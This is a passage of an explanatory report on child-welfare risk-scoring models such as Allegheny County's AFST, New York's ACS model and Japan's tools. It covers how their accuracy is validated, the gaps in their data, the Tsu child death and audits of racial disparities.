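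The two kinds of test gave the same conflicting results on the Allegheny calls. The standard model did better on the usual test, but the counterfactual model did better on the doubly robust one, which also showed that the standard model underestimated risk. A test on screened-out calls alone found no difference between the models, because the standard model's errors were concentrated among families the agency had investigated.

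Nobody knows the true answer for real families, so Coston and colleagues also compared the predictions with what workers later did. If workers judge risk reasonably well, children placed in care should have the highest predicted risk and screened-out children the lowest. The counterfactual model's predictions followed that order, but the standard model rated more of the screened-out calls as high risk than of any other group. With both models set to screen in half of all calls, the standard model would have screened in just over half of the cases that ended in placement, and the counterfactual model 73%. In predicting placement among investigated cases, the standard model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, while the counterfactual model had a better but still modest AUC of 0.62.

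These results show that past help can badly distort a model built on real hotline data, and that the usual test can miss the distortion. They don't mean that the AFST misses half of the children who go into care, because the researchers' standard model predicted new referrals. The later versions of the AFST predict removal, for which the bias may be in the opposite direction.

The method depends on three assumptions:

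- **One family's investigation doesn't change another family's outcome.** The researchers consider this reasonable.
- **The data include everything that influenced both the screening decision and the later outcome.** Nobody can test this. If a screener hears a child screaming behind the caller, sends the referral on and doesn't record the scream, the screened-out calls that look the same in the database were probably less dangerous. A model built on them will then underestimate the risk.
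- **Every kind of call had some chance of a screen-out.** The researchers suggest leaving out calls for which investigation was almost certain.

The third assumption excludes the invented families with a 40% risk. The hotline had investigated all of them, so the records contain no similar screened-out families from which to estimate their risk. The method also doesn't solve the proxy problem. It works with new referrals because they are recorded for everyone, but Allegheny County stopped using new referrals as a target.

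### Do high scores go with injuries?

The AFST's developers have responded to the criticism that their tool merely predicts what the agency will do. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) checked the tool's scores against records that the agency had not produced.

The Pittsburgh rates for abuse injuries in the previous section come from this study, which covered 83,311 referrals of 47,305 children and counted both emergency visits and hospital admissions. The full comparison looks like this:

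| Reason for hospital visit | Top 5% of scores, per 100 children | Lower half of scores, per 100 children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 14.5 | 4.9 | 3 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 |

The researchers also looked at visits for cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause, and found no association with the score. If high-scoring children had simply used the hospital more, or been easier to match to its records, they would probably have had more cancer visits too.

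The developers trained the model to predict removals, but it also identified a group with ten times the rate of abuse injuries. This is good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits. Removal is therefore a usable proxy for physical harm when the aim is to rank large groups of children.

The same figures show that the proxy also misses many abuse injuries. Among 10,000 scored children, about 10 of the 500 in the top 5% would have a visit for an abuse injury. The rate in the lower half is only 0.2 per 100, but that half has 5,000 children, so about 10 of them would also have such a visit.

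The figure for injuries from any cause is weaker evidence of maltreatment, since most childhood injuries are accidents. In *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012) examined 260,294 hospital admissions of children under five in England for fractures or head or neck injuries between 1997 and 2009. Hospitals coded 3.2% of them as related to maltreatment. The true share is probably higher because doctors miss some abuse. Even so, poor housing and unsafe roads could explain part of the threefold difference in Pittsburgh.

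Injury records also leave out most neglect, the subject of many hotline calls. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, 70% of the maltreated children had no documented injury before doctors diagnosed the maltreatment. Past help also affects hospital records, as it does agency records. Some high-scoring children in Pittsburgh were in foster care or receiving services during the follow-up, which may have lowered their injury rate.

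Two other comparisons, both co-written by Emily Putnam-Hornstein, another of the AFST's designers, had similar results. *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* (Putnam-Hornstein, Prindle and colleagues, 2021) found that risk scores in San Diego County were strongly associated with maltreatment-related injuries and unrelated to other medical visits. In a later, unpublished analysis quoted by Child Welfare Monitor, children in the top tenth of scores had about five times the rate of maltreatment visits of those in the lower half. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, 2018) used a model built on New Zealand children born in 2010 to score those born in 2011. The model, which New Zealand never put into use, predicted substantiated maltreatment, and its scores were also associated with injuries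 and deaths.

Developers could try to avoid the proxy by training a model to predict medical diagnoses of abuse. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes one such model, which used only insurance claims. It found most of the maltreated children but also flagged a large share of the others. The researchers advised against using such a model in place of human judgement.

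### Deaths and near-deaths

In more recent work, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared Hello Baby scores, which are for newborns rather than hotline referrals, with deaths and near-deaths from violence, accident or maltreatment before the age of three. Newborns in the top 5% of scores were 5.5 times as likely to die or nearly die from these causes as the other 95% (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 9.0). Vaithianathan and co-author Putnam-Hornstein receive continuing funding for work with Allegheny County.

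The study also gives some evidence against the argument that such scores only measure poverty. The researchers used two simpler rules to pick groups of the same size, one drawn at random from families eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and the other made up of teenage mothers. Those groups had about three times the risk of death or near-death. The model did better than either rule, so its score seems to reflect more than low income, although Medicaid eligibility is a crude measure of poverty.

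The model was much better at predicting removals. Newborns in the top 5% were about 20 times as likely as the others to enter care, and they accounted for 54% of all removals. (The paper calls this 54% the precision, but it is the sensitivity. The precision was 19.9%.) A relative risk of 5.5 implies that the same group accounted for about 23% of the deaths and near-deaths, or roughly 21 of the 93. The programme would not have prioritised the children in the other 72 or so cases.

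The newest evidence for hotline models is less direct. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) show that higher scores were associated with more referrals and removals in the western county. Both are events in the agency's own records, so a model that had learned only the habits of callers and caseworkers could produce the same result.

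## What does the model not know about the family?

Even if removal were a perfect stand-in for harm, a hotline model could use only the facts in its databases. Most US models use family demographics (though not race) and past child welfare records, and some add criminal, public health or benefits data, according to *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022). These sources omit some parts of a family's life completely, though they describe others in detail.

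### How facts go missing

The most obvious gap is the phone call itself. As the belt-mark example showed, the model in the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied leaves out the current referral. They see this as an advantage because workers' subjective judgements and mistakes have less influence on the score. Before screening, a hotline supervisor passes emergencies, such as an infant locked in a car, straight to a duty caseworker or the police. For other referrals, someone has to consider the call alongside the score. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched Allegheny County's screeners do this in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*.

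Facts that make a child safer are also hard to find in a database. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) examines notes in which caseworkers brought in grandparents and other relatives to support parents under stress. A capable grandmother who takes the children every weekend does not appear in court or benefits records. Treatment records can be misleading because they don't always show recovery. If a father enrols at a public alcohol clinic, the record of his enrolment may raise his child's score, and it stays on file after he finishes the course and stops drinking.

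Other records exist but are held in systems the model can't access. The DCDA draws on Colorado's statewide child welfare system, so it can use a referral made in Denver but not a file in Utah. Records of treatment that a private insurer paid for are usually unavailable too.

A family's file can still list a problem after it has been resolved. In one case, a mother told her caseworker that her home had rodents and that the landlord was slow to act. The caseworker called the landlord, which helped, but then did a home safety assessment, which put the hazard permanently on the mother's file.

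Information can also end up under the wrong person. Two men may share a name and a year of birth, or a clerk may list the uncle who reported the abuse as the alleged perpetrator. In the Japanese city of Tsu, officials recorded what they learned about one girl in her two sisters' charts and never opened a case record for her. The girl later died, and the committee that reviewed her death warned in Mie Prefecture's *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (2024) that this practice can cause information to be missed. Software can also mix up inputs, and a later section describes a fault in which the AFST did so.

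Finally, staff may fill in a field late or never. Saxena and colleagues describe a boy who was kicking and punching people at school. His caseworker told the mother to keep him away from violent videos and games, and acknowledged only much later that he needed a psychological evaluation. Until then, any field for such evaluations would have been empty in the data a model used.

### How a blank lowers a score

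Many predictors are counts or yes-or-no facts, such as the number of earlier referrals or whether a parent has had drug treatment. If the software finds no matching record, it usually enters zero or "no". It then treats a family whose history is recorded elsewhere the same as a family with no history.

Suppose a model starts every child at −3.5, adds 0.4 for each earlier referral and adds 0.6 if a parent has had drug treatment. It converts the total, *t*, into a predicted risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). Two families face the same allegation, live in similar homes and have the same past, including a parent's drug treatment. One has always lived in the county and used its public clinic. The other arrived last year from another state, where private insurance paid for the treatment.

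| | Long-term resident family | Newly arrived family |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earlier referrals | 3 | 3 |
| Actual drug treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Referrals in the database | 3 | 0 |
| Treatment in the database | Yes | No |
| Total | −1.7 | −3.5 |
| Predicted risk of removal | 15.4% | 2.9% |

The resident family's predicted risk is more than five times as high, although the only difference is where the records are. The 2.9% may be a good estimate for most families with empty records, because most of them really have had no earlier referrals or treatment, but it is a bad estimate for this family. If such families are rare, the error would barely affect the model's overall accuracy.

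The resident family's score can also be wrong. If the mother finished treatment two years ago and her own mother has since moved in to help, the prediction is still 15.4%, because the model has no field for either fact.

Developers could instead fill in blanks with the county average. If that were one earlier referral and a 20% chance of treatment, the new family's predicted risk would be 4.8%. But the software can do this only if the data show that a record is missing, and a search finds nothing whether a family has no history or its record is missing. A field for "moved here within the past year" would help if the old data included enough such families.

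Missing information can also raise the score. If a model counts attendance at health checks as a sign of safety, a family whose attendance nobody recorded will look riskier. Some gaps are also informative. For example, a child welfare model in Japan's Hiroshima Prefecture uses missed health checks and missed vaccinations as predictors.

### What caseworkers write down

Saxena and colleagues worked with a non-profit agency that serves families for a Midwestern state's child welfare department. They obtained 12,391 case notes on 462 families referred around May 2019, and followed the families until the end of 2021 or until the agency discharged them. The notes came from the team that helps parents get their children back, so they describe families after an investigation, not when the hotline call came in.

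The researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together. They gave it starting words for four themes: risks in the family, protective factors, economic conditions (such as "rent" and "job") and procedure (such as "court" and "attorney"). It produced 19 topics, which four of the researchers labelled after reading typical notes. For the families with more than 40 contacts, they split the notes into ten equal parts, in date order, and measured how prominent each topic was in each part.

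Risks, economic problems and procedural matters rose and fell during a case. One mother was about to lose her job, and the caseworker offered to help her find another and sort out her student loans. Partner violence and children's medical needs also came and went, and staff could often address them. Poor housing and insecure work were more persistent. A score calculated on a single day would reflect the family's circumstances at that point in the case.

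The notes also record difficulties caused by the agency and the courts. One parent was still waiting to hear from a domestic violence service and a therapist. Another couple missed supervised visits because they were looking for a stable home, which they believed the judge would want to see. One caseworker felt uncomfortable supervising visits by both parents together, given the father's history of violence and his mental health, and cited an unfinished assessment as a reason not to hold them. All this happened under a federal law that generally requires a state to seek to end parental rights once a child has spent 15 of the past 22 months in foster care.

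A missed visit looks like a parent's failure in a database, whatever caused it. Saxena and colleagues argue that models that ignore how risks rise and fall give families inflated scores and lead to unnecessary investigations. That is plausible, but they did not run a risk model on these families, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is or how often it occurs. A topic's prominence also measures how much caseworkers wrote about it, not how dangerous it was.

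### The girl in Tsu

The girl whom Tsu's officials had recorded on her sisters' charts died on 26 May 2023, aged four. The next month, police arrested her mother on suspicion of inflicting the fatal injuries. In February 2022, the girl's nursery had reported bruises on her cheeks and ears to the local child guidance centre, which handles child protection for Mie Prefecture. The centre decided not to take her into temporary custody. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the prefecture made this decision "based on an artificial intelligence assessment".

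The software shows how often the centres took the child into custody in similar earlier cases. For this girl the figure was 39%. It reflects what staff did in the past and doesn't estimate the danger she was in.

The timing contradicts the early press accounts. Kishimoto and Kudo, two researchers at Osaka University, found in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (2025) that staff obtained the 39% figure the day after they made their decision. The official review committee also concluded that the software's analysis had played almost no part in the decision. Results normally appeared the next day, and the login records contained no sign that the caseworker or any manager had looked at one on the day of the decision. The vendor, AiCAN, says its system is designed to show results immediately, but this doesn't affect the evidence from the logins.

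Missing information mattered much more. On the centre's risk assessment sheet, staff had ticked "no" for items that nobody had checked. The software matches cases by the answers on that sheet, so the false answers may well have made this case resemble milder ones. The committee didn't calculate how much they changed the 39% figure, which the head of the centre later said had seemed about right.

The nursery's own records also showed that the girl's weight had barely changed in about a year, at an age when children normally gain steadily, but nobody recognised this as possible neglect or passed the measurements on. She stopped attending nursery in July 2022, and she missed a health check. The 39% figure stayed the same for more than a year because the centre had not met the family again. The centre did not realise how long she had been away from nursery until about ten months after she was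 last there.

AIST (2021), the research institute where the software originated, had already pointed out that so much is unknown when a report of abuse comes in that even experienced staff find it hard to decide quickly. The review committee mainly blamed staff for interviewing the mother at her front door, trusting her cooperative manner and failing to check on the girl in person. It recommended improving the software and training staff to use it more. Kishimoto and Kudo note that none of the committee's five members appeared to be an AI specialist, so its findings about what staff did carry more weight than its expectations for the software.

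### Japan's national tool

Japan's Children and Families Agency had meanwhile been developing a separate national tool, at a cost of about 1 billion yen. According to Kishimoto and Kudo, it was trained on some 5,000 abuse records. Staff answered 91 questions about a case, and the tool produced scores from 0 to 100 for the need for temporary custody and for the risk of further abuse.

*児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (Nomura Research Institute, 2025) describes how ten local governments tested the model in September and October 2024. They picked 100 past cases to cover different kinds of abuse, family circumstances and custody decisions. Staff acted out the emergency meeting at which they would normally decide on custody and entered what had been known at the time. Senior staff then judged whether each score was reasonable.

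| Judgement by senior staff | Custody score | Further-abuse score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to use | 8 | 3 |
| Could not judge | 1 | 5 |

Staff therefore questioned 63 of the 100 custody scores. Kishimoto and Kudo count 62, leaving out the case that staff could not judge. Unseen Japan, a news site, wrote that the tool had rated 62 cases as substantially low risk, but staff considered only 41 of the scores too low. The site also reports that the tool gave 2 to 3 points out of 100 to the case of a child who said that their mother had repeatedly beaten their head against the floor.

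These numbers measure how often experienced staff disagreed with the scores, not how often the scores were wrong about what later happened to the children. The staff were reviewing cases from their own offices, and the 100 cases were not a random sample. Still, staff judged far more scores too low (41) than too high (13), and in a custody decision a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

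When the researchers asked staff what had gone wrong, many answers concerned missing information. The form had no place for a child's fear of a carer, or for weight loss that fell short of a fixed medical cutoff. It also had no place for grandparents who could take the child in, which helps explain some of the scores that were too high. Other questions were too coarse. Staff had to record a slight graze the same way as a set of old and new bruises, and one minor report from years ago the same way as a run of recent, similar reports. Staff also said that the further-abuse score gave too much weight to past contact with the agency and too little to the carer's present state.

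When staff could tick only a few items, the tool showed a wide range instead of a precise-looking number. Senior staff complained that wide ranges did not help with decisions. But in three cases they judged a wide range reasonable, partly because they had also known very little at that point.

An expert panel had required that no high-risk case get a low score, and the tool did not meet this condition. The panel advised postponing the national launch. Newspapers reported in March 2025 that the agency had shelved the tool, but officially the agency postponed the release and changed its approach.

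### Would more data help?

Nomura Research Institute was sceptical that training the model on more cases would fix such failures, though some experts thought that 5,000 records were too few. If the form has no question about a child's fear of a carer, another 50,000 completed forms will not give the model that information.

Adding questions would fill some of these gaps, but staff would have to answer them in the middle of an emergency. Some staff warned during the test that a longer form would be a burden, and the experts advising the agency thought adding many more was unrealistic.

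Pooling records from several places can remove information. Hiroshima Prefecture built separate models for four municipalities and a combined one. The combined model learned from more children, but it could use only the fields that all four municipalities held, so it lost data such as missed health checks. The separate and combined models were about equally accurate with the same shared fields, but the separate models tended to do better when they could also use local fields. Some children whom the municipalities were already supporting because of known risks still got low scores.

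Linking more databases could correct the invented newcomers' score. If the county obtained the other state's referrals and the private insurer's treatment records, both families would have a predicted risk of 15.4%. But the records that an agency can get most easily are usually its own government's. Suppose that a parent in each family has also had treatment for depression, and that the county adds data from its public mental health clinic with a weight of 0.5. The resident family's risk rises to about 23%, while the newcomers, who were treated privately, stay at 2.9%. The county has more data, and the gap between two equally risky families is wider. (The next section asks whether poorer families bear more of this error.)

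Case notes could supply much of what the databases lack, including the grandmother, the month-long job loss and the reason for a missed visit. Nomura Research Institute expects models that learn from such text to be more useful in the long run, though centres first need to write their records in a more standard form. A model could then distinguish the graze from the bruises without staff having to answer another question.

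Saxena and colleagues, who know such notes well, advise against using them to predict risk. The notes investigators write at the start of a case, when a prediction would be most useful, contain first impressions and sometimes contradictory facts. Some caseworkers describe a child's mood in detail, while others write down only the essentials, so a model could wrongly rate a family as troubled because its caseworker was thorough. Inexperienced workers may leave out their own mistakes. A worker may also mention a problem, such as bullying at school, only because it came up that day. And language models can pick up racial and cultural bias from the words people choose. These are good reasons for caution, but the researchers didn't compare a text-based model with one that uses only database fields, so they haven't shown that the notes would make predictions worse.

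The loss of privacy is more certain. Parents under court supervision often cannot refuse an assessment or a class, and each produces more records about them. Some states have sent every parent to the same services regardless of need. A parent who objects may be recorded as uncooperative, which at least one older risk assessment counted as a sign of danger. In seven workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of the system, Stapleton and colleagues found that most opposed the current models. Some suggested using the data to evaluate agencies and their workers instead, or to direct help to families before any maltreatment occurs. The researchers recruited many of the parents through an advocacy organisation, so their views may not be typical.

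Japan is starting with a more limited use of text. It plans to use software to transcribe and summarise interviews, which would save staff time now and could provide material for a predictive model later. In January 2026, the Children and Families Agency's *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* (2026) invited bids for work that included putting national AI tools for child guidance centres on the government's cloud system. Nomura Research Institute had raised concerns about storing interview records on servers shared with other organisations, because the records contain highly sensitive details of abuse.

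Text-based models could also make the notes less informative. One father in the Midwestern notes told his caseworker that he had been out of touch because he had alcohol poisoning and felt ashamed. If parents learn that such admissions can raise a risk score, some will probably stop making them.

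## Do the errors fall more heavily on some families?

Neither the AFST nor New York City's model uses race as a predictor, but both use facts that are more common among Black families than white ones. It is hard to say whether the models therefore treat Black families worse, because people measure this in different ways and a model can look bad on one measure and good on another. Some compare the scores each group gets. Others compare how often the model raises false alarms or misses children in each group, or ask whether the agency's decisions became more or less equal once staff had the tool.

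### How equal scores produce unequal errors

Suppose an agency scores 1,000 children in each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, judges later remove 40% of flagged children and 5% of unflagged ones, so a flag means the same thing in each. But the model flags 300 children in group A and 100 in group B, because more families in group A have the kinds of records that precede removal.

| | Group A | Group B |
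|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later removed | 120 | 40 |
| Flagged, not removed | 180 | 60 |
| Not flagged, later removed | 35 | 45 |
| Not flagged, not removed | 665 | 855 |
| Flags that are right | 40% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 21.3% | 6.6% |
| Removed children the model missed | 22.6% | 52.9% |

The false-positive rate is the share of children who stay at home that the model flagged. It is 180 out of 845 (21%) in group A and 60 out of 915 (7%) in group B, so a child who stays at home is about three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The model also misses more than half of the removed children in group B, but fewer than a quarter of those in group A.

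A flag from this model means the same risk in both groups, but the false alarms fall mainly on group A. Better programming would not resolve this conflict, because an imperfect model cannot have the same precision and the same two error rates in both groups when their base rates differ, as they do here (15.5% in group A and 8.5% in group B). The agency could lower group A's false-positive rate by using a higher cutoff for that group. A flag would then mean a higher risk in group A than in group B, and the model would miss more of group A's removed children.

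The example also assumes that removal records measure danger accurately. If judges remove children from group A more readily than equally endangered children from group B, a score can match the removal rates in both groups and still overstate the danger in group A. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites some evidence of this. In research from Michigan, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that difference, so most of it arose elsewhere in the system.

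There is also evidence that the underlying risk differs by race. Poverty seems to cause maltreatment as well as correlate with it, and Black families in the United States are more often poor. In several studies that accounted for income, the racial gaps in referrals and foster care shrank, and some reversed. A higher average score for Black children could therefore reflect real danger, unequal treatment in the past, or both.

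### The ACLU's audit of the AFST

The ACLU audited the AFST with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that does statistical work on human rights. The auditors had county data on referrals from 2010 to 2014, the weights of the version in use in July 2021, which they call V2.1, and three months of live data from early 2021. They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published.

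When the auditors looked at each child's own score, similar shares of children from Black and non-Black families had each score from 1 to 20, except at the two ends. But when the auditors gave each household a single label, as the county does, 33% of Black households would have been high risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. The auditors counted a household as Black if the data recorded anyone on the referral as Black. The number of children does not explain the gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than non-Black households of the same size.

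That difference in scores doesn't show whether a high-risk label was more often wrong for Black households, for the reason the table above illustrates. The auditors came closer to answering that question with the cross-AUC, which measures how often a model ranks a removed child from one group above a child from the other group who stayed at home. The AFST did significantly worse for Black people on this measure. The ACLU still declined to say whether the tool was "fair", because every such test treats removal as the correct answer, and removal is the agency's own action.

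The audit is most useful on the predictors. Several of them record whether anyone in the household has ever been in a given public system, however long ago:

| Someone in the household has ever... | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| been in the Allegheny County Jail | 65% | 40% |
| been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

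A family can do nothing to remove these marks. The jail predictor counts a stay whatever the charge, and even if no conviction followed.

The auditors then refitted the model without the "ever in" predictors. Its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could have dropped them with almost no loss of accuracy by the developers' measure. But the racial gap shrank only slightly. On referrals with five or more people, the county's rule would have recommended investigation for 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black ones, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the "ever in" predictors, the gap was 15.6 points. Other predictors presumably carry much of the same information, so an agency that wants more equal scores probably won't get them by deleting a few fields.

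### Disability and the use of public services

V2.1 also drew three predictors from the county's behavioural health records. They show whether the child has a record there, whether the alleged perpetrator has one, and how long ago a parent last used the service. The ACLU found people in the data who were identical on every predictor except the alleged perpetrator's record. Scores were 0 to 3 points higher when the alleged perpetrator had a record. A 3-point increase is enough to raise a score from 15 to 18, the threshold for the high-risk protocol.

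The first and third versions of the AFST also use diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders, some of which have counted as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Some versions have also used eligibility for Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit partly for disabled people, as a predictor. When the auditors refitted V2.1 without any behavioural health data, its AUC again barely changed.

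The extra points depend on both whether a parent needed help and where the parent got it. When two families have the same difficulties, the one that relies on public services will tend to get the higher score, as with the invented newcomers in the previous section.

It is much less clear how much error this adds. The matched comparison isolates the effect of a record on the score, but the extra points would be justified if children in those homes were at greater risk. An agency could check by comparing what happened to children whose parents had public treatment with what happened to those whose parents had private treatment, but it would need the private records. AFST screeners don't see the values of the predictors behind a score, so they have to guess whether a high score comes from last month's injury or from a parent's visit to a clinic years ago.

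### New York City's 279 variables

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used its own model since 2018. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) draws on an internal ACS technical audit that its reporters obtained through a public records request. The model uses 279 variables to estimate the chance that a child will suffer severe harm, and its builders fitted it to cases from 2013 and 2014 in which children were severely harmed.

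The score is used once an investigation is under way. It flags a few hundred cases a month, from among tens of thousands of investigations a year, for review by senior specialists. The specialists may tell the investigators to interview more relatives, call a teacher or consult a lawyer or clinician. A false alarm here means closer scrutiny for a family already under investigation.

The variables include expected ones, such as earlier injuries to a child, but also the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the family's borough and community district. According to the internal audit, some variables, such as geography, "may act as partial proxies for race".

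The model also counts how many calls the agency has received about a child and how many minutes they lasted. Callers report Black families in New York at seven times the rate of white families. The model cannot easily distinguish calls made out of spite from those made out of concern. One mother whom The Markup interviewed had gone through two investigations that the agency found to be baseless. She blamed the first on a former boyfriend and the second on a business partner.

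ACS conceded in its audit that its data probably contained some "implicit and systemic biases", because it investigates some families at disproportionate rates. A sharply critical 2026 article in Defector reports that the audit also found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributed partly to those biases and partly to genuine differences. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that the agency checks whether the model performs similarly for every racial group. Neither article gives false-positive or false-negative rates by race, so outsiders can't tell how the errors are distributed. There are many errors, though, since the agency itself says that predictions of something as rare as severe harm "are more likely to be incorrect than correct".

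The extra review's effect on decisions is also unknown. ACS has not studied whether it changes how cases end, including whether children leave home, and says an experiment to find out would not be feasible. The audit did find that the model identified past cases that ended in harm better than ACS's old method, which picked cases for review by simple criteria, such as a child under one year old or a caretaker who had misused drugs.

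Correcting a wrong flag is harder in New York than in Allegheny County, because ACS doesn't tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers that the model has flagged a case. The caseworker is often the person most likely to know that the calls about a family came from an angry former partner. ACS has also extended its use of models, and Defector counts six algorithms. According to the Social Science Research Council, the agency uses risk scores to class families as high or low risk when deciding whether they are ready to leave preventive services. A false alarm at that stage could keep a family under supervision for longer.

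### Oregon, California and the Justice Department

Two states gave up their tools partly because of concerns about racial bias. The Oregon Department of Human Services stopped using an algorithm in child abuse cases in 2022, after critics warned that it could disproportionately affect Black families. California began piloting a tool in 2016 to help its hotlines prioritize the highest-risk calls, and dropped the project after three years. According to The Markup, citing the news outlet The Imprint, a state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias.

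These withdrawals do not prove that such models discriminate, though they are often cited as proof, because both states acted on fears about what a tool might do. Los Angeles County said in 2024 that it had found no increase in racial bias while piloting a different model, but that too is an agency's assessment of its own tool.

In 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining the AFST for possible civil rights violations. The Markup mentioned the inquiry in May 2025 but reported no outcome. Without a finding, the inquiry shows only that federal lawyers took the complaints seriously enough to look into them.

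### Did investigations become more equal in Allegheny County?

The strongest evidence in the AFST's favour comes from comparing the county's decisions before and after August 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 referrals for general protective services made between January 2010 and September 2019. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract to the county. They still work with the county and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. Katherine Rittenhouse, the first author, declares no such ties.

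Before the tool was introduced, the hotline investigated referrals involving Black children more often than those involving white children, by 10.9 percentage points. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Much of the original gap reflected differences in the referrals, so the researchers also compared referrals with similar allegations, callers, children and risk scores. They calculated scores retrospectively for referrals made before the tool existed. Among similar referrals, the gap fell by 3.1 points from 6.4, or nearly half.

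The change was largest at the top of the scale. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6.0 points, from 9.2 to about 3. Most of these referrals come under the high-risk protocol, which screens them in by default.

Readers are more likely to have seen the figure of 83%. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* states that the AFST cut the disparity for the highest-risk referrals by that much, "from 10.6% to 1.8%". Those numbers come from a 2023 working paper by the same three researchers, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They are differences, in percentage points, between the investigation rates for Black and white referrals. If the hotline had investigated 60% of the white referrals in this group, a gap of 10.6 points would mean that it investigated 70.6%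 of the Black ones. The working paper covered only scores of 19 and 20 and used data up to the end of 2020. The published version, whose 65% reduction is the figure to cite, covers the wider group and uses data that end earlier, to keep the pandemic out of the results.

The published version also includes a qualification that the county's summary omits. In the yearly figures, the overall gap dropped sharply when the AFST was introduced but then rebounded, and the improvement lasted only among the highest scores.

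A before-and-after comparison can credit the tool with the effect of something else that changed at about the same time. The researchers could check for this in removals because state law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse whatever the score. Using those referrals as a comparison group, they estimated that the AFST narrowed the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48%. The estimate is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. They could not run the same check on screening decisions because the county investigates every referral in the comparison group.

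The AFST closed the gap mainly by raising the investigation rate for high-scoring referrals, and the working paper's charts suggest that the increase was concentrated among white families. Hotline staff seem to have been screening out white families whose records resembled those of Black families they investigated, and the default reduced that leniency. This is a clear gain for someone who worries that abuse or neglect of white children is being missed, but it offers less to a Black parent who wants fewer investigations.

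### Errors in the decisions, by race

Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted probable mistakes in the screening decisions, as a share of all referrals in each group:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a child entered foster care within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Screened in, but no child entered foster care within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
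| Screened in, but investigators substantiated nothing | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All six figures improved. The researchers conclude that the AFST reduced inequality and made decisions better for both groups. Interpreting the second row requires caution, because an investigation can help a family without ending in foster care. The researchers added the third row for this reason.

The table is much stronger evidence that both groups gained than that errors became equal. The first row's gap between Black and white referrals was about 1.5 points both before and after the tool. The second row's gap went from 5.8 points to 5.6. Only the third row's gap narrowed noticeably, from 3.1 points to 2.4. In relative terms, missed children fell by 22% among white referrals and by 11% among Black referrals. An earlier evaluation that the county commissioned from outside researchers similarly found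 that the AFST had reduced racial disparities in screening rates but had possibly widened them in accuracy.

One drawback was that, among referrals scoring 18 to 20, the share that the hotline investigated without a later foster care placement rose in both groups. One would expect this from a rule that makes investigation the default for high scores.

### What workers do to the gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Using county data from August 2016 to July 2018, they calculated that if the AFST had made the screening decisions alone, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. The gap was 9 points in the decisions that workers actually made with the tool.

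Both studies can be right because they make different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool with reducing inequality because they compare workers who have the tool with workers before they had it. Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with the tool by itself, and they credit the workers with reducing the tool's inequality. Together, the results suggest that the AFST alone would have produced the widest gap (about 20 points), workers alone a narrower one (about 11), and workers with the AFST the narrowest (about 8 or 9). The studies cover different years and count children and referrals differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But Cheng and colleagues also found that decisions made with the tool were somewhat less unequal than those made before it.

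A default that limits workers' discretion could narrow the gap between Black and non-Black families with the same score, while workers' disagreement with the score narrows the gap across all families. Suppose the county had investigated every household with the high-risk label and no others. The gap among households with the same label would be zero, because the county would have treated them identically. But by the ACLU's figures, it would have investigated 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black ones, an overall gap of 13 points. Only a worker who considers more than the score, or a different model, can address a difference in the scores themselves.

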